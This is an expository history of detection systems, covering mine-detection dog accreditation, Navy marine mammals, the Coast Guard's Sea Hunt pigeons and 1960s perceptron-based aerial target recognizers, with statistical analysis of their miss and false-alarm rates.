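Humanitarian deminers work under the International Mine Action Standards, which have covered the accreditation of dogs since about 2003. National authorities adapt these standards. For example, the Lebanon Mine Action Center (LMAC) reissued its national standards, including *NMAS 09.40 Guide for the use of MDD* (2023), after the international ones changed. *IMAS* (2023), an update on the international standards, lists a new protocol on the skills required of handlers, team leaders and instructors.

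Authorities usually accredit the dog and handler as a team, which makes sense given what happened when Zuckerman rotated handlers. A dog's pass with one person is weak evidence of how it would work with another. Accreditation also has to be renewed. The UK government's *National Canine Training and Accreditation Scheme* (2021) sets out what private explosives-dog teams must do to become and stay accredited. In the United States, a standard from the forensic standards body ASB (2021) covers certification, maintenance training and record keeping.

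Examiners need to leave test mines in the ground for some time before the examination, a practice known as soaking. The disturbed soil settles and the scent of the people who dug it fades, while traces of explosive spread into the soil around the mine. If the mines were buried only the day before, as in the British trial of 1943, a dog that recognizes only fresh digging can pass. Examiners can also dig empty holes when they bury the mines, because a dog that sits at the holes as readily as at the mines has not learned to find explosives.

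Even a well-designed test field gives weak evidence of a dog's detection rate if it contains few mines. If a team must find ten out of ten, the success-run formula gives 95 percent confidence only that the dog finds at least 74 percent of mines under those conditions. A dog that finds 80 percent of mines would pass about 11 percent of the time, and one that finds 90 percent would fail about 65 percent of the time.

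Retesting can make the result more or less convincing. The 80 percent dog's chance of accreditation rises to 29 percent if it needs to pass only one of three tests, and falls to about one in 800 if it must pass all three. Three passes amount to 30 successes, just enough to demonstrate the 90 percent that the US Army's engineers wanted in 1944. That conclusion holds only if the examiners count every attempt and the dog's ability has not changed between tests.

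The result also depends on the weather and the ground. *Detection of landmines by dogs*, published by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, reports a trial near Kabul in 2002 and 2003 that investigated why dogs miss some mines and found that humidity was a key factor. Dogs found many mines when the sun first reached the ground and the overnight moisture was evaporating. Their success then dropped, but improved later in the morning as the air dried. A dog that passes a test at sunrise may therefore do worse an hour or two later.

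Water can hide a mine from a dog. On 3 June 1971, an American dog in Vietnam named Abby alerted to an artillery shell attached to a tripwire, a buried mortar round and a hidden 500-pound bomb, all on one trail. She did not alert to a 35-pound anti-tank mine under a muddy puddle, and a soldier spotted the mine instead. That same month, the Pentagon's research director, who was trying to secure the next year's budget, told a congressional committee that dogs had "proven to be superior time and time again".

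Demining organizations still disagree about whether to rely on dogs. Kirk reported in 2013 that the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, rejected them as unproven, while the Mines Advisory Group had used them for years. According to a demining organization that Evans cites, 16 people had died by November 2010 in 17 accidents on land in Herat, Afghanistan, that dogs had searched for anti-vehicle mines. But in 2018 the board that reviews the international standards confirmed that two separate searches by animal teams are enough to consider an area clear.

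Two dogs that each find 90 percent of the mines would together find 99 percent if their misses were independent. The benefit is smaller when the dogs miss mines for the same reasons, as with Skinner's three pigeons. If half of each dog's misses are mines that no dog could smell that day, the combined rate is only about 95 percent. Searching again on a different day, in different weather, would help more than bringing a second dog an hour later.

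Two dogs can also miss the same mine because neither went near it. Digger, a Swiss organization, has developed a harness with satellite positioning and an audio link for dogs that search off leash. The GICHD decided in 2019 to test the system in real minefields, with the animal-detection charity APOPO running the trials in Cambodia. When a dog misses a mine, the dog's recorded track can show whether it passed over the spot without reacting or never searched there.

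## Navy dolphins and sea lions, and Coast Guard search pigeons

The US Navy has worked with dolphins and sea lions for more than sixty years. In their documented jobs, the animals find things underwater and report to a handler, and people decide what to do next. In the late 1970s, the Coast Guard tried pigeons in a similar role, looking for people lost at sea from beneath a helicopter. The birds spotted more targets than the crew in three rounds of tests, but the Coast Guard stopped using them in 1983.

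### Finding, marking and fetching

The Navy's programme began in 1959 with a Pacific white-sided dolphin called Notty. The Navy hoped that studying how dolphins swim would improve its torpedoes, ships and submarines, according to *U.S. Navy Marine Mammal Program*, a brochure from SPAWAR Systems Center San Diego, which then ran the programme. The Navy later tried more than a dozen species. *Project Deep Ops* (Bowers and Henderson, 1972) describes killer whales and pilot whales that learned to find cylinders fitted with sound beacons and carried recovery gear down to them in their mouths. The killer whales dived as deep as 850 feet. Today the Navy relies on bottlenose dolphins and California sea lions, according to *Marine Mammal Program*, a page from NIWC Pacific, the San Diego centre that trains them.

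A dolphin sends out clicks and listens for the echoes, so it can find a silent object on a cluttered harbour floor, where electronic sonar does poorly. A sea lion has no sonar, but it sees well in dim light and can tell where an underwater sound comes from. The Navy calls each combination of animals, handlers and equipment a system. Isegoria's *US Navy Marine Mammal History Page* (2003), a blog copy of the Navy's history page, describes four of these systems.

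| System | Animal | Task | How people check the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mk 4 | Dolphin | Mark mines moored above the seabed | Divers inspect the marked object |
| Mk 5 | Sea lion | Attach a line to a practice mine | The crew hauls up the line |
| Mk 6 | Dolphin, later also sea lion | Mark an unauthorized swimmer or diver | Guards go to the spot |
| Mk 7 | Dolphin | Mark mines on the seabed | Divers inspect the marked object |

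A mine-hunting dolphin works from a small boat. When its handler signals, it searches the area and comes back, then gives one response if it has found something like a mine and another if it has not. After a positive report, the handler sends it down again with a marker to leave near the object. The negative response distinguishes a dolphin that searched and found nothing from one that did not search. It also lets a trainer measure both missed mines and false alarms, by sending the dolphin to some places with a dummy mine and some without.

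The sea lions have an easier recognition problem. Each practice mine carries a pinger, which the sea lion follows to depths of up to 1,000 feet before attaching a grabbing device. Because an engineer built this cue into the target, there is little doubt about what the animal has learned to follow. If it attaches the device to the wrong object, the crew find out when they pull up the line.

Mk 6 teams served in Vietnam in 1970 and 1971 and in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. In 2003, mine-hunting dolphins worked in the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. These deployments show that commanders were willing to use the animals, but they are poor evidence of how well the animals detect saboteurs or mines. A pier guarded by dolphins may go undamaged because they deterred an attack or because nobody planned one. Accounts of Umm Qasr often credit the dolphins with helping to find more than 100 mines and booby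 traps, but that count, even if accurate, leaves out any mines they missed.

NIWC Pacific says that dolphins easily find mines that electronic sonar struggles to detect, but it gives no missed-target or false-alarm rates. The Naval Undersea Museum's *Marine Mammals* says that dolphins and sea lions find objects faster and better than divers or undersea vehicles. Both institutions are part of the Navy. Their claims may well be true, but there is less public evidence for them than for the claims about the Coast Guard's pigeons.

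### The "attack dolphin" claims

Animal-rights activists and journalists have long suggested that the Navy trained dolphins as offensive weapons, and in some versions the dolphins killed enemy swimmers in Vietnam. SOFREP, a military news site, still calls the Mk 6 animals "attack dolphins" in an article title. NIWC Pacific dismisses the claims as rumours. It says they spread because of a 1973 film, *The Day of the Dolphin*, and because the Navy kept the programme's real missions secret until the early 1990s and so could not answer the rumours.

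The Navy's denial is hard for outsiders to check because of the years of secrecy, and the Navy is the organization accused. No published Navy record supports the claims either. An attack role would fit badly with the animals' known training, because an animal that marks every diver it meets is useful only if a guard then identifies the diver. An armed animal would also threaten the Navy's own divers. This makes the story less plausible but doesn't disprove it, since the Soviet army deployed anti-tank dogs that could not tell its own tanks from the enemy's.

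### Replacing the dolphins with robots

In 2012 the Navy unveiled Knifefish, an underwater robot that was supposed to take over mine-hunting from the animals in 2017. The animals were still working in 2022, when the Navy again tried to end their mine-hunting. The South China Morning Post reports that Congress refused because the new technology could not yet match a dolphin at finding mines. The resulting law, printed in the notes to *10 U.S.C. § 8754*, forbids the Navy to spend money on ending the protected parts of the programme, or on preparing to end them by substantially reducing training. According to the newspaper, the ban applies until the Navy deploys systems that are at least as good.

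To show that a robot is as good as a dolphin, the Navy would have to send both over the same planted mines and count each one's misses and false alarms. The result could depend on the seabed chosen, because a robot might match the dolphins on clean sand but do much worse in a harbour full of scrap.

Robots have since worked in a real minefield. In late August 2026, six months into the war with Iran, US Central Command declared the Strait of Hormuz clear of mines, four months after the clearance began (Slayton, 2026, *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*). *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) credits the work to human divers and underwater drones. The Navy is still looking for better equipment, and in October it chose three companies as winners of a competition to modernize its mine clearance (Ceder, 2026, *Navy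 selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology*). The animals also protect nuclear-armed submarines, which a Pentagon official quoted by the U.S. Department of War called a particularly important part of their work outside mine hunting.

### Three pigeons under a helicopter

The crew of a search helicopter has to fly, navigate and watch the instruments while scanning a glaring sea for something as small as a head and a life jacket. Pigeons can take in more of a scene at once than people and will keep watching for hours. In the first of two reports titled *Project Sea Hunt*, the project's director, Simmons (1979), traces the idea of using them to a workshop his Navy laboratory held in 1976. The Coast Guard joined the flights in 1978 and later paid for further development.

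*Project Sea Hunt* (Simmons, 1981) describes the improved version, in which three pigeons rode in a container with clear windows under the helicopter, facing roughly ten, two and six o'clock. When a bird saw a red, yellow or orange object, it pecked a key that turned on a light in the cabin and sounded a tone in the trainer's helmet. The light showed which bird had pecked, and so where the crew should look. Each bird could see about 200 degrees, so neighbouring birds' views overlapped, and pecks from two of them narrowed the direction further.

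An electronic filter screened out stray pecks. The trainer could set it to require four, six or eight pecks within four to seven seconds. As with the radiologist's criterion, a stricter setting would produce fewer false alarms but more misses.

Simmons trained the birds from a trailer beside Kaneohe Bay in Hawaii. An orange plate appeared at intervals on a raft, and pecking earned grain only while the plate was visible. He moved the raft farther away, played helicopter noise at more than 100 decibels, and lengthened the waits until some lasted over 75 minutes. To pass, a pigeon had to detect more than 90 percent of the targets at over 650 metres and average less than one false alarm an hour. The birds then practised in helicopters over a floating orange ball. The three pigeons that finished took an average of 169 hours to train.

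During flights, a bird got food only if a crew member had also seen the target. The helicopter circled the ball until someone saw it, but the trainer did not have time to check all the other orange objects on the sea, so a pigeon that correctly reported a distant red sail could go unrewarded. The birds were supposed to report coloured objects, but they were fed only for those that a less observant human could confirm. Simmons acknowledged that stray boats with orange decks or red sails had degraded the training.

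### Birds against lookouts

The table gives the share of targets that the birds and the people on board detected. In the Hawaiian tests, only the first pass over each target counted, because a helicopter on a real search would usually fly over an area only once.

| Test | Opportunities | Birds | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1978, orange ball | 89 | 90% | 38% |
| Hawaii, 1980, red or orange ball | 7 | 86% | 29% |
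| Hawaii, 1980, large orange buoy | 12 | 83% | 58% |
| California, 1982, nearly calm sea | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| California, 1982, waves of 2 to 6 feet | 16 | 75% | 50% |

In the 1978 tests, the people knew roughly where the ball was, and the trainer told them where to look when a bird pecked. Without this help, they would probably have scored below 38 percent. On the other hand, Simmons left out eight passes, some of them because unexpected orange objects, which a real search would include, had confused the results.

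The 1980 tests were a better comparison because the trainer kept the birds' reports from the crew. They also tested generalization, since the pigeons had trained on a 14-inch orange ball and now had to find a red ball and buoys about six feet across. The 20 targets also included one life raft, which both the birds and the crew detected. The pass-by-pass results show that the pigeons detected every target that the crew saw on the first pass, and seven more, although only a person could tell whether a report was worth following up.

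Engineers from the Coast Guard's research centre ran the 1982 test off San Francisco. Their evaluation is in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Project SEA HUNT*, a packet of articles, letters and test results. The target was a reddish-brown panel with a life jacket attached, made to look like a survivor clinging to an overturned boat. The pigeons spotted it from up to 2.8 nautical miles away, and the human lookouts from up to 1.5. The evaluators called Sea Hunt the first system they had tested that beat human lookouts in daytime searches for very small targets.

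That conclusion rests on few observations. Together the birds and lookouts detected 21 of the 24 targets, which means that both found 15, the birds alone found five, and the lookouts alone found one. If the birds and lookouts were equally good, there would be about an 11 percent chance of the birds finding at least five of the six targets that only one group found. The evaluators got a stronger result by also counting who saw a target first. By that measure the birds did better on 13 of 18 targets, which would happen by chance a little less than 5 percent of the time. The evaluators called the test a rough evaluation and wanted more data.

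It is also fairly clear that the pigeons had learned to respond to colour, because their trainer meant them to use that cue. During a real search in 1979, they reported an orange-looking tree stump. But off San Francisco they ignored large ships with a lot of red and orange on them, one of which came within 400 yards. Perhaps they had learned to respond only to small patches of colour, or perhaps they had learned to ignore boats because pecking at them went unrewarded. Showing them a small boat and a large buoy of the same colour would have helped to tell which explanation was right.

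### Four false alarms an hour

In the 1980 tests, the system gave an average of 3.9 false alarms per hour of searching. Simmons points out that some of these were correct reports of coloured objects that the crew never saw, so the true rate was lower. Skinner's three birds pooled their signals to steer one bomb, whereas any one of the Sea Hunt pigeons could raise the alarm. The Sea Hunt arrangement reduces misses but adds the birds' false alarms together. A pigeon could make almost one false alarm an hour and still pass its training, so three qualified birds could make nearly three an hour.

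Even 3.9 false alarms an hour was tolerable. Over a three-hour search for one life raft, that rate means about 12 false alarms and, with luck, one real sighting. If the crew spends three minutes checking each false alarm, the checks take up a fifth of the search. That is a lot of time, but the crew could recover from every one of these errors, and people who missed half the targets had good reason to accept them.

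Individual pigeons were less dependable than the system as a whole. On 69 percent of the test flights, one bird failed by Simmons's standards, usually because it gave too many false alarms. No two birds failed on the same flight, so the others could cover for the one that did. But if the birds failed independently at the rates he reports, two or more would fail together on about 12 percent of flights, and a dozen flights without a double failure would happen by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The test series was too short to show whether glare or turbulence could disrupt all three birds at once. Faulty equipment stopped two of the 13 searches.

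### Reporting a target and steering toward it

A Sea Hunt pigeon could take several seconds to satisfy the filter, and the crew could take several minutes to confirm its report. If corrections to Skinner's glide bomb had arrived that late, the bomb would have swung farther and farther off course. No one could have checked a peck before it affected the bomb's steering, either. An animal that only reports a target can be slow or wrong without doing much harm, because a person checks the report before anyone acts on it.

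A false alarm from a dolphin wastes a dive, and one from a pigeon wastes fuel, but the same mistake in a weapon could destroy the wrong ship. A search animal's misses can be more serious than its false alarms, because a ship may strike a mine that the dolphin failed to report, or a search may move on from a man in the water. Crews can limit this danger by continuing to look for themselves while the animal searches.

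Reporting animals can also practise between missions. The Sea Hunt birds had 2.5 hours of ground training for every hour of test flight, and a trainer could replace one that had begun to peck when there was no target. According to SOFREP, the Navy releases its animals into the open ocean almost daily, and only a few have failed to return. A pigeon in a bomb could practise in a simulator, but it would make only one real flight, so no one could correct a fault afterwards.

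A narrow task makes all this easier, because a handler can test a dolphin on mines or a pigeon on orange floats without establishing whether it understands anything about war or rescue. Aircrews accepted the pigeons based on how well they did their task. A Coast Guard officer recalled that the crews were bemused at first but "quite impressed" after a few passes. Marine and Coast Guard pilots supported further work in letters to the project.

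### Why the Coast Guard stopped

Sea Hunt therefore had the main advantages that helped get the Navy's animals into service, and it had better published test results. Neither of Simmons's reports gives a reason for ending the project. The second, written in July 1981, recommended operational tests at a Coast Guard air station. In a letter dated 3 January 1983, the head of the Coast Guard's research office ended the operational evaluation, also without giving a reason. The San Francisco tests had finished about two weeks earlier, and according to the letter, a project member was still analysing the data. The engineers' evaluation came out in July 1983 and treated further work as possible. Poor results are therefore unlikely to have been the cause.

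Later accounts differ on why the pigeon project ended. We Are The Mighty's *That time the Coast Guard tried using pigeons for sea rescues* blames federal budget cuts. Scott (2001), in *Pigeons can help with searches at sea*, says that officials found the birds inflexible and of limited use, and thought that training them and their handlers cost too much. Neither is a contemporary record, but earlier documents partly support both. An article in the U.S. Coast Guard packet describes "shaky" funding that moved from one agency to another. It also says that few people were willing to trust pigeons with important tasks, however well the birds scored.

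In February 1979 the birds joined a real search for five men missing in a small boat. On the birds' second day, the helicopter made an emergency landing at sea. The crew survived, but the container broke away and the three birds were lost. Press reports said the helicopter had run out of fuel. The project had to train replacements. The Coast Guard later judged the mounting unsuitable for long-term use on its helicopters, which it was about to replace. Simmons advised waiting for the new model before designing a new mounting. He also wanted a simulator before any long-term deployment, because helicopter flights gave the trainers too little control over what the birds saw.

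J. E. Foels, an officer writing for the Coast Guard air station at Barbers Point, raised the most serious objection in September 1978. He called the pigeons much more efficient than people at finding small objects of a particular colour, but asked how often crews were "likely to be searching for something orange". Most small boats were white or blue, and in most of the cases he had worked on, the people aboard had stowed their life jackets under the bow. He recommended a cost-benefit study. Simmons replied that ships and aircraft commonly carried red, orange or yellow safety equipment, and he was already teaching the birds to find red and yellow. His 1981 report contains no cost-benefit study, and all the targets in its tests were brightly coloured.

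Training matched need more closely for the Navy's animals than for the Coast Guard's pigeons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Marine Mammal Systems (MMS)*, the Navy developed its fleet systems for jobs where equipment was inadequate or safety was a concern. A dolphin trained to find mines could do the whole job, and the alternative might be to send a diver. The Coast Guard already had lookouts in every search helicopter, who missed many orange floats but could also recognize other targets, such as a white boat.

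## The first learned recognizers of targets in aerial photographs, 1960 to 1967

In the early 1960s, the CIA wanted a machine that would show its busy photo interpreters where to look in film from spy planes and satellites, as a Sea Hunt pigeon did for a helicopter crew. Staff at its photo-interpretation centre, which became the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) in 1961, had kept up with the film only by working overtime. O'Connor (2023), in *Undercover Algorithm*, quotes an estimate by the centre's director, Arthur Lundahl, of 200,000 hours of overtime in one building. In August 1960 the first successful CORONA satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than U-2 spy planes had in four years, though less sharply. Within two months, Lundahl asked for research on machines that could tell man-made features from natural ones and find particular shapes.

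During the Cuban Missile Crisis in late 1962, American pilots flew 168 low-level missions in less than 25 days over sites the interpreters already knew, so the interpreters looked at the same places again and again. John Cain, who ran the centre's research and development, wrote in the CIA's *National Photographic Interpretation Center Technical Development Program June 1963* that the centre had reached a "performance plateau" because highly trained people were spending their time on a first scan of pictures that showed nothing important or repeated other pictures. His tentative first goal was a system that would scan film quickly and mark the photographs likely to have intelligence value. The most promising candidates included what his staff called "biological computers", whose forerunner was the Perceptron.

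### How the Mark I Perceptron learned

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, with Navy funding, to test a theory of how brains learn to recognize things. A lens projected a picture onto a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Each unit in the next layer was wired to several sensors in a partly random pattern and fired if enough of them were active. The machine multiplied each firing unit's signal by an adjustable weight and added up the results to reach its answer. It stored the weights as the settings of 512 potentiometers, or variable resistors. Training changed the weights but not the wiring.

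Cornell's engineers explained the learning rule in a handout called "Paper Perceptron", which is attached to the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963). The handout's model has ten units and learns to tell the letter P from E, each shown in four positions. A unit fires if the letter covers at least four of its sensors. The model starts with 10 and adds the weight of every unit that fired. A positive total means P and a negative total means E.

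All the weights begin at zero. The first P gives a total of 10, which is correct. The first E also gives 10, which is wrong, so the trainer corrects the weights. If the wrong total is S and N units fired, each of their weights changes by −2S/N, which changes the total from S to −S. Here three units fired, so each of their weights falls by 20/3, rounded to 7, and the new total is −11.

The next letter is a P in a different position. It fires seven units, including two of the three whose weights the trainer has just lowered, so its total is 10 − 7 − 7 = −4, and the model now classifies it as an E. Raising all seven weights by 1 brings the total to 3, which is correct again. Because correcting one letter can spoil another, the trainer has to keep going through the letters until none produces an error. The model eventually gets all eight right, though two of the totals are only 1 away from zero.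 The handout tests the model on the same eight letters used in training, so the result shows that the rule can fit its examples but not that the model can recognize a new letter.

### Silhouettes of ships

Albert Murray, an engineer at the same laboratory, tested whether the Mark I could help photo interpreters. The machine could not use real aerial photographs. O'Connor writes that its sensors could register shades of grey, but Murray, who ran the experiments, says in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (1961) that it had no grey scale. He called a photograph reduced to 400 black or white squares an unintelligible hodgepodge. His group therefore traced objects from photographs, filled in the outlines, and projected the silhouettes.

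| Target | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Letter X, among nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X-shaped cross, among other shapes, one look | 12 of 12 | 16 of 60 |
| The same cross, four looks | 6 of 6 | 1 of 30 |
| Ship against clutter | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Aircraft inside a protective earth wall | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

In the letter test, the machine found every X but also reported 59 percent of the other letters as X. It mistook every E and every O for X but only one K in ten, although a person would think K looked more like X. The weights were therefore probably not measuring crossed diagonal strokes.

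Murray found two ways to reduce the false alarms. One was to project each picture in four positions and combine the answers. This worked a little like pooling the responses of several pigeons, because the picture reached different sensors each time and the mistakes did not always coincide. The other was to train the machine to reject some non-targets as well as to accept targets. With both methods, the machine raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the cross, though by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as 10 percent. Murray saw a difficulty in using this for real film. A trainer can show a machine many of the targets it will meet but only a tiny sample of everything else, so the machine has to generalize even better about what to reject than about what to find.

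The ship results look good, but every ship was the same silhouette at the same angle. Murray varied its position and the clutter around it, which was a useful test but didn't show whether the machine could recognize a different ship, or the same ship after a turn. The aircraft test was more demanding in one respect, because the machine had to respond to an aircraft inside its earth wall and ignore both an empty wall and an aircraft in the open. It mostly succeeded, though its training had included only a few empty walls and no aircraft in the open.

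### From the 1963 briefings to the 1966 contract

In March 1963, with the Navy about to stop funding the Perceptron, Lundahl sent Cain a handwritten note asking whether it was "something we want to support". Cain's staff attended a briefing on it that month and another on Conflex I, a learning machine that the Air Force was funding. They described Conflex as apparently derived from the Perceptron. Their CIA memo of 2 April recommended supporting Cornell's research, which they thought thorough but slow, and looking further into Conflex before making a decision.

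By then, Cornell was working mainly on preparing photographs for the Perceptron. Its programs compared the brightness of each point with the average around a square frame centred on it. If the difference was more than about twice the usual variation within the frame, they counted the point as part of an object. In one photograph, a frame 16 points wide reproduced a group of buildings well, while a frame of 8 broke them into pieces and a frame of 32 merged them. Another program then cut out each silhouette, moved it to the centre, turned it upright and scaled it to a standard size.

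Cornell reported that a classifier trained on such silhouettes put 444 of 450 aircraft, ships and other objects in the right category and raised 8 false alarms on 270 other shapes. But the engineers had synthesized the silhouettes to look like the output of their programs instead of extracting them from photographs. The test therefore skipped finding the objects, which the engineers described in the same set of papers as by far the hardest part of the problem.

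Cain's staff soon decided that the main weakness of every such machine was its need for pictures in a standard position and size. Training a Perceptron to know one type of aircraft at 100 positions in the frame, 36 angles and five sizes would mean using 18,000 versions of one silhouette. The CIA's *Research and Development Project Approval Request for an Automatic Target Recognition Study* (1965) gives the same weakness as the reason years of research had not produced a working recognizer. According to the request, a Perceptron would probably fail if an image had turned or moved since training. Murray's ship test suggests that this was too pessimistic about movement, since the Mark I found the ship in all 12 positions he tried when it appeared alone, but he kept the ship at one angle.

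In January 1966 NPIC awarded its first target recognition contract that did not include the Perceptron. In the justification that O'Connor quotes, officials wrote that every system so far had "serious deficiencies", without singling out Rosenblatt's machine. The Mark I went to the Smithsonian in 1967. The contract ended NPIC's work on the machine, and O'Connor treats it as the end of Perceptron research there. But the centre had not abandoned the method, since it was still paying another contractor to test a classifier that corrected its weights after errors.

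### Philco's tank detector

Engineers at Philco set the weights differently. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published their design in 1964, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints Kanal's 1991 account of it. Each feature unit in the first layer responded to one small patch of the photograph, and the patches overlapped. Two further levels of units combined the weighted outputs and classified the picture as containing a tank or not.

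In Kanal's view, Rosenblatt's group had no reliable way to train a network with several layers, so Philco estimated the weights at each level statistically instead of correcting them after each mistake. Kanal's account does not give the formula, but a common method shows the idea. Suppose a feature unit fires on 40 of 50 photographs with tanks and on 10 of 50 without. It is four times as likely to fire when a tank is present, so it gets a weight of log 4, or about 1.4. A unit that fires equally often on both gets a weight of zero. One odd photograph changes these counts only slightly, whereas under Rosenblatt's rule the trainer would keep adjusting the weights until the machine got that photograph right. This method does not prevent shortcuts, though. If most of the tanks stood beside a road, a unit that responded to roads would get a high weight.

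Before classification, the engineers applied the Laplacian, which adds the brightness of a point's four neighbours and subtracts four times the brightness of the point. If the whole photograph becomes 10 units brighter, both quantities rise by 40 and the result does not change. Areas of uniform brightness become zero, and edges stand out. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 1962 Philco report that recommends the operation because it "eliminates absolute brightness scale". The detector therefore could not have told its two sets of photographs apart by overall brightness alone, which is what happens in the legend that later grew up around this work. It could still have responded to the edges of shadows, which the Laplacian keeps.

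Kanal recalled that the detector "worked well enough in practice" that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, although the project had been unclassified until then. He gives no error rates. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* finds no mention of either a failure or a field trial in the 1964 paper. The photographs seem to have been taken from low altitude in similar light. If so, the detector is less likely to have relied on the weather, but nobody had tested it in different weather either. The number of photographs apparently matches the legend, which usually has 100 with tanks and 100 without, with half of each held back for the test. Even a detector that found all 50 unseen tanks could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6 percent.

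The Army's decision is some evidence that its officials thought the detector promising, since they would have had little reason to hide a failure of no military interest. It also kept outsiders from checking the results. The detector did not lead to a working system, because the money promised to Philco went to a group working on coherent optical filtering, which compares a photograph with a stored pattern by passing light through both. Kanal, who thought his own method better, attributed this to enthusiasm for the expected speed of optical processing.

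### A classifier that did not care which way up the tank was

The CIA's *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) gives the fullest error rates from these years. NPIC had hired the contractor that wrote it, whose name is blacked out, to solve the problem of rotation. The contractor's engineers replaced the usual scanning spot with a long, narrow slit that swept across the picture and measured all the light passing through it at once. Moving an airfield in the direction of the sweep made the same signal arrive slightly earlier or later, and moving it along the length of the slit did not change the signal. The engineers repeated the sweep with slits at many angles, so that turning the airfield mainly changed the order in which the signals arrived. Any measurement that did not depend on when the signals arrived would be about the same wherever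 the airfield was and whichever way it pointed.

The engineers built two systems on this principle. The time-domain system compared the signal with ten reference waves and counted how often each one matched. The frequency-domain system measured how much of the signal lay in different frequency bands and reduced this to 400 values of +1, 0 or −1. It could have produced 5,000, but the machine that punched them onto paper tape was too slow. Both systems were supposed to feed Conflex I, but its disc memory failed, so the engineers simulated the machine on ordinary computers. The program started with weights of zero, moved them one step up or down when an answer was wrong or inconclusive, and repeated the examples until it completed a pass without an error.

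| | Time-domain system | Frequency-domain system |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Tanks | Man-made objects of many kinds |
| Targets recognized | 88.9% | 76.9% (362 of 471) |
| Backgrounds recognized | 61.4% | 63.2% (258 of 408) |
| False-alarm rate | 38.6% | 36.8% |
| Pictures in the test | New | New and familiar, pooled |

The engineers also give an overall score of 84.3 percent for the time-domain system, but that figure depends heavily on the mix of pictures. The system scored 88.9 percent on pictures with tanks and 61.4 percent on pictures without them, so about five in every six test pictures must have shown tanks. A machine that labeled every picture "tank" would have scored about 83 percent. On film where only one picture in 100 contained a tank, the time-domain system would have scored about 62 percent.

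The frequency-domain system's general results are harder to interpret because they combine two kinds of test (see the last row of the table). The engineers ran some generalization tests on new pictures, but most of their experiments were what they called memorization tests, which were easier to set up. These tested the classifier on its training pictures after turning or shifting them. The 76.9 percent could therefore hide a large difference between familiar and new pictures. If three-quarters of the target pictures were familiar and the system recognized 82 percent of those, it would have recognized only 62 percent of the new ones.

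Pooling was less of a problem for the engineers' own purpose, which was to show that the recognition rate stayed the same when a picture moved or turned. A memorization test can show that. In one test with new pictures, the time-domain system recognized 45 of 50 tanks in the standard position, and 45, 45 and 43 of 52 after successive quarter turns. Chance alone could easily produce these differences. As the engineers acknowledged, such a result does not prove that rotation has no effect. With about 50 pictures at each angle, they could have missed a modest effect.

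It is less clear what the classifiers had learned about their targets. The engineers of the time-domain system could see that the second and third sine waves did most to separate tanks from backgrounds, but could not tell which part of a tank made the difference. In tests with simple shapes, the frequency-domain system learned to tell an octagon from a circle in three passes, but needed more than six for pairs that look more different to a person, such as a triangle and a semicircle. Its engineers thought inconsistent scanning might partly explain this.

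"Target" was also a broad category. The pictures of targets included roads, dams, railways and whole cities, while most of the backgrounds were open country or water. Irwin (2024), in *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, argues that a target in this period was something an institution had already defined as hostile. The frequency-domain system could at best have learned from these examples to recognize things that people had built, but not whether an institution had defined them as hostile.

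### Training until nothing was wrong

The engineers suspected they had over-trained the classifier. They had kept correcting it until it made no errors on the training pictures, some of which were very poor examples of their class. They thought forcing the weights to fit those pictures had degraded the classifier's model of the class, which may have caused some of the test errors.

Their suspicion was reasonable, because the frequency-domain classifier had 400 weights. With that many, a classifier of this kind can usually separate a few dozen pictures into two groups even if someone labels them at random. A perfect training score is therefore weak evidence that it has found anything tanks have in common. Suppose 29 of 30 training tanks are sharp and one is a blur in a snow-covered field. The classifier may get the 29 sharp ones right early on, then adjust its weights in the last passes until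 it also classifies the blur as a tank. It may then classify other blurs in snow as tanks too. To prevent this, the engineers could have held back some pictures and stopped training when the score on those began to fall, but they had so few that they could hardly spare any. They wanted a collection of 10,000 to 20,000.

### Forty-eight frames for each target

Suppose NPIC had used the frequency-domain system on 10,000 frames, 100 of which held a target. At the reported rates, it would have flagged 77 of the frames with targets and 3,643 (36.8 percent) of the 9,900 empty ones. An interpreter would have had to look at 3,720 frames, about 48 for each target the system flagged. Cazares's cargo scanner had the same problem, but this system's would have been worse because its false-alarm rate was seven times as high.

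| Frames that hold a target | Frames flagged, out of 10,000 | Flagged frames for each real target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,685 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 4,081 | 5.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,720 | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,684 | 479 |

The contractor's tests resembled the first row of the table. More than half of the pictures contained targets, so about seven in ten flags were correct. Real film would have been closer to the bottom of the table. The engineers had chosen pictures in which a clearly outlined target filled about a tenth of the frame. To show the machine targets that large, an operator would have had to divide each reconnaissance photograph into many small frames, nearly all without a target.

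Lowering the threshold would have found more targets but also flagged many more empty frames. If the scores follow bell curves like those in Heeger's example, the reported rates correspond to a d′ of only about 1.1. At that level, the system would have had to flag about 72 percent of the empty frames to find 95 percent of the targets, so the interpreter would still have had to examine most of the film. The engineers knew that a low enough missed-target rate would mean inspecting every picture. They still thought misses were usually worse than false alarms, and gave the example of Cuba, where a false report of missiles would have been embarrassing but missing real ones could have been disastrous.

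The engineers recommended a prototype screening device for use with human interpreters, who could dismiss a false alarm by looking at it. They did not propose letting the machine choose what to attack, and it could not have been trusted to do so. In the example with 100 targets, screening cuts the number of frames to inspect by 63 percent and loses 23 targets. Discarding the same share of frames at random would lose about 63.

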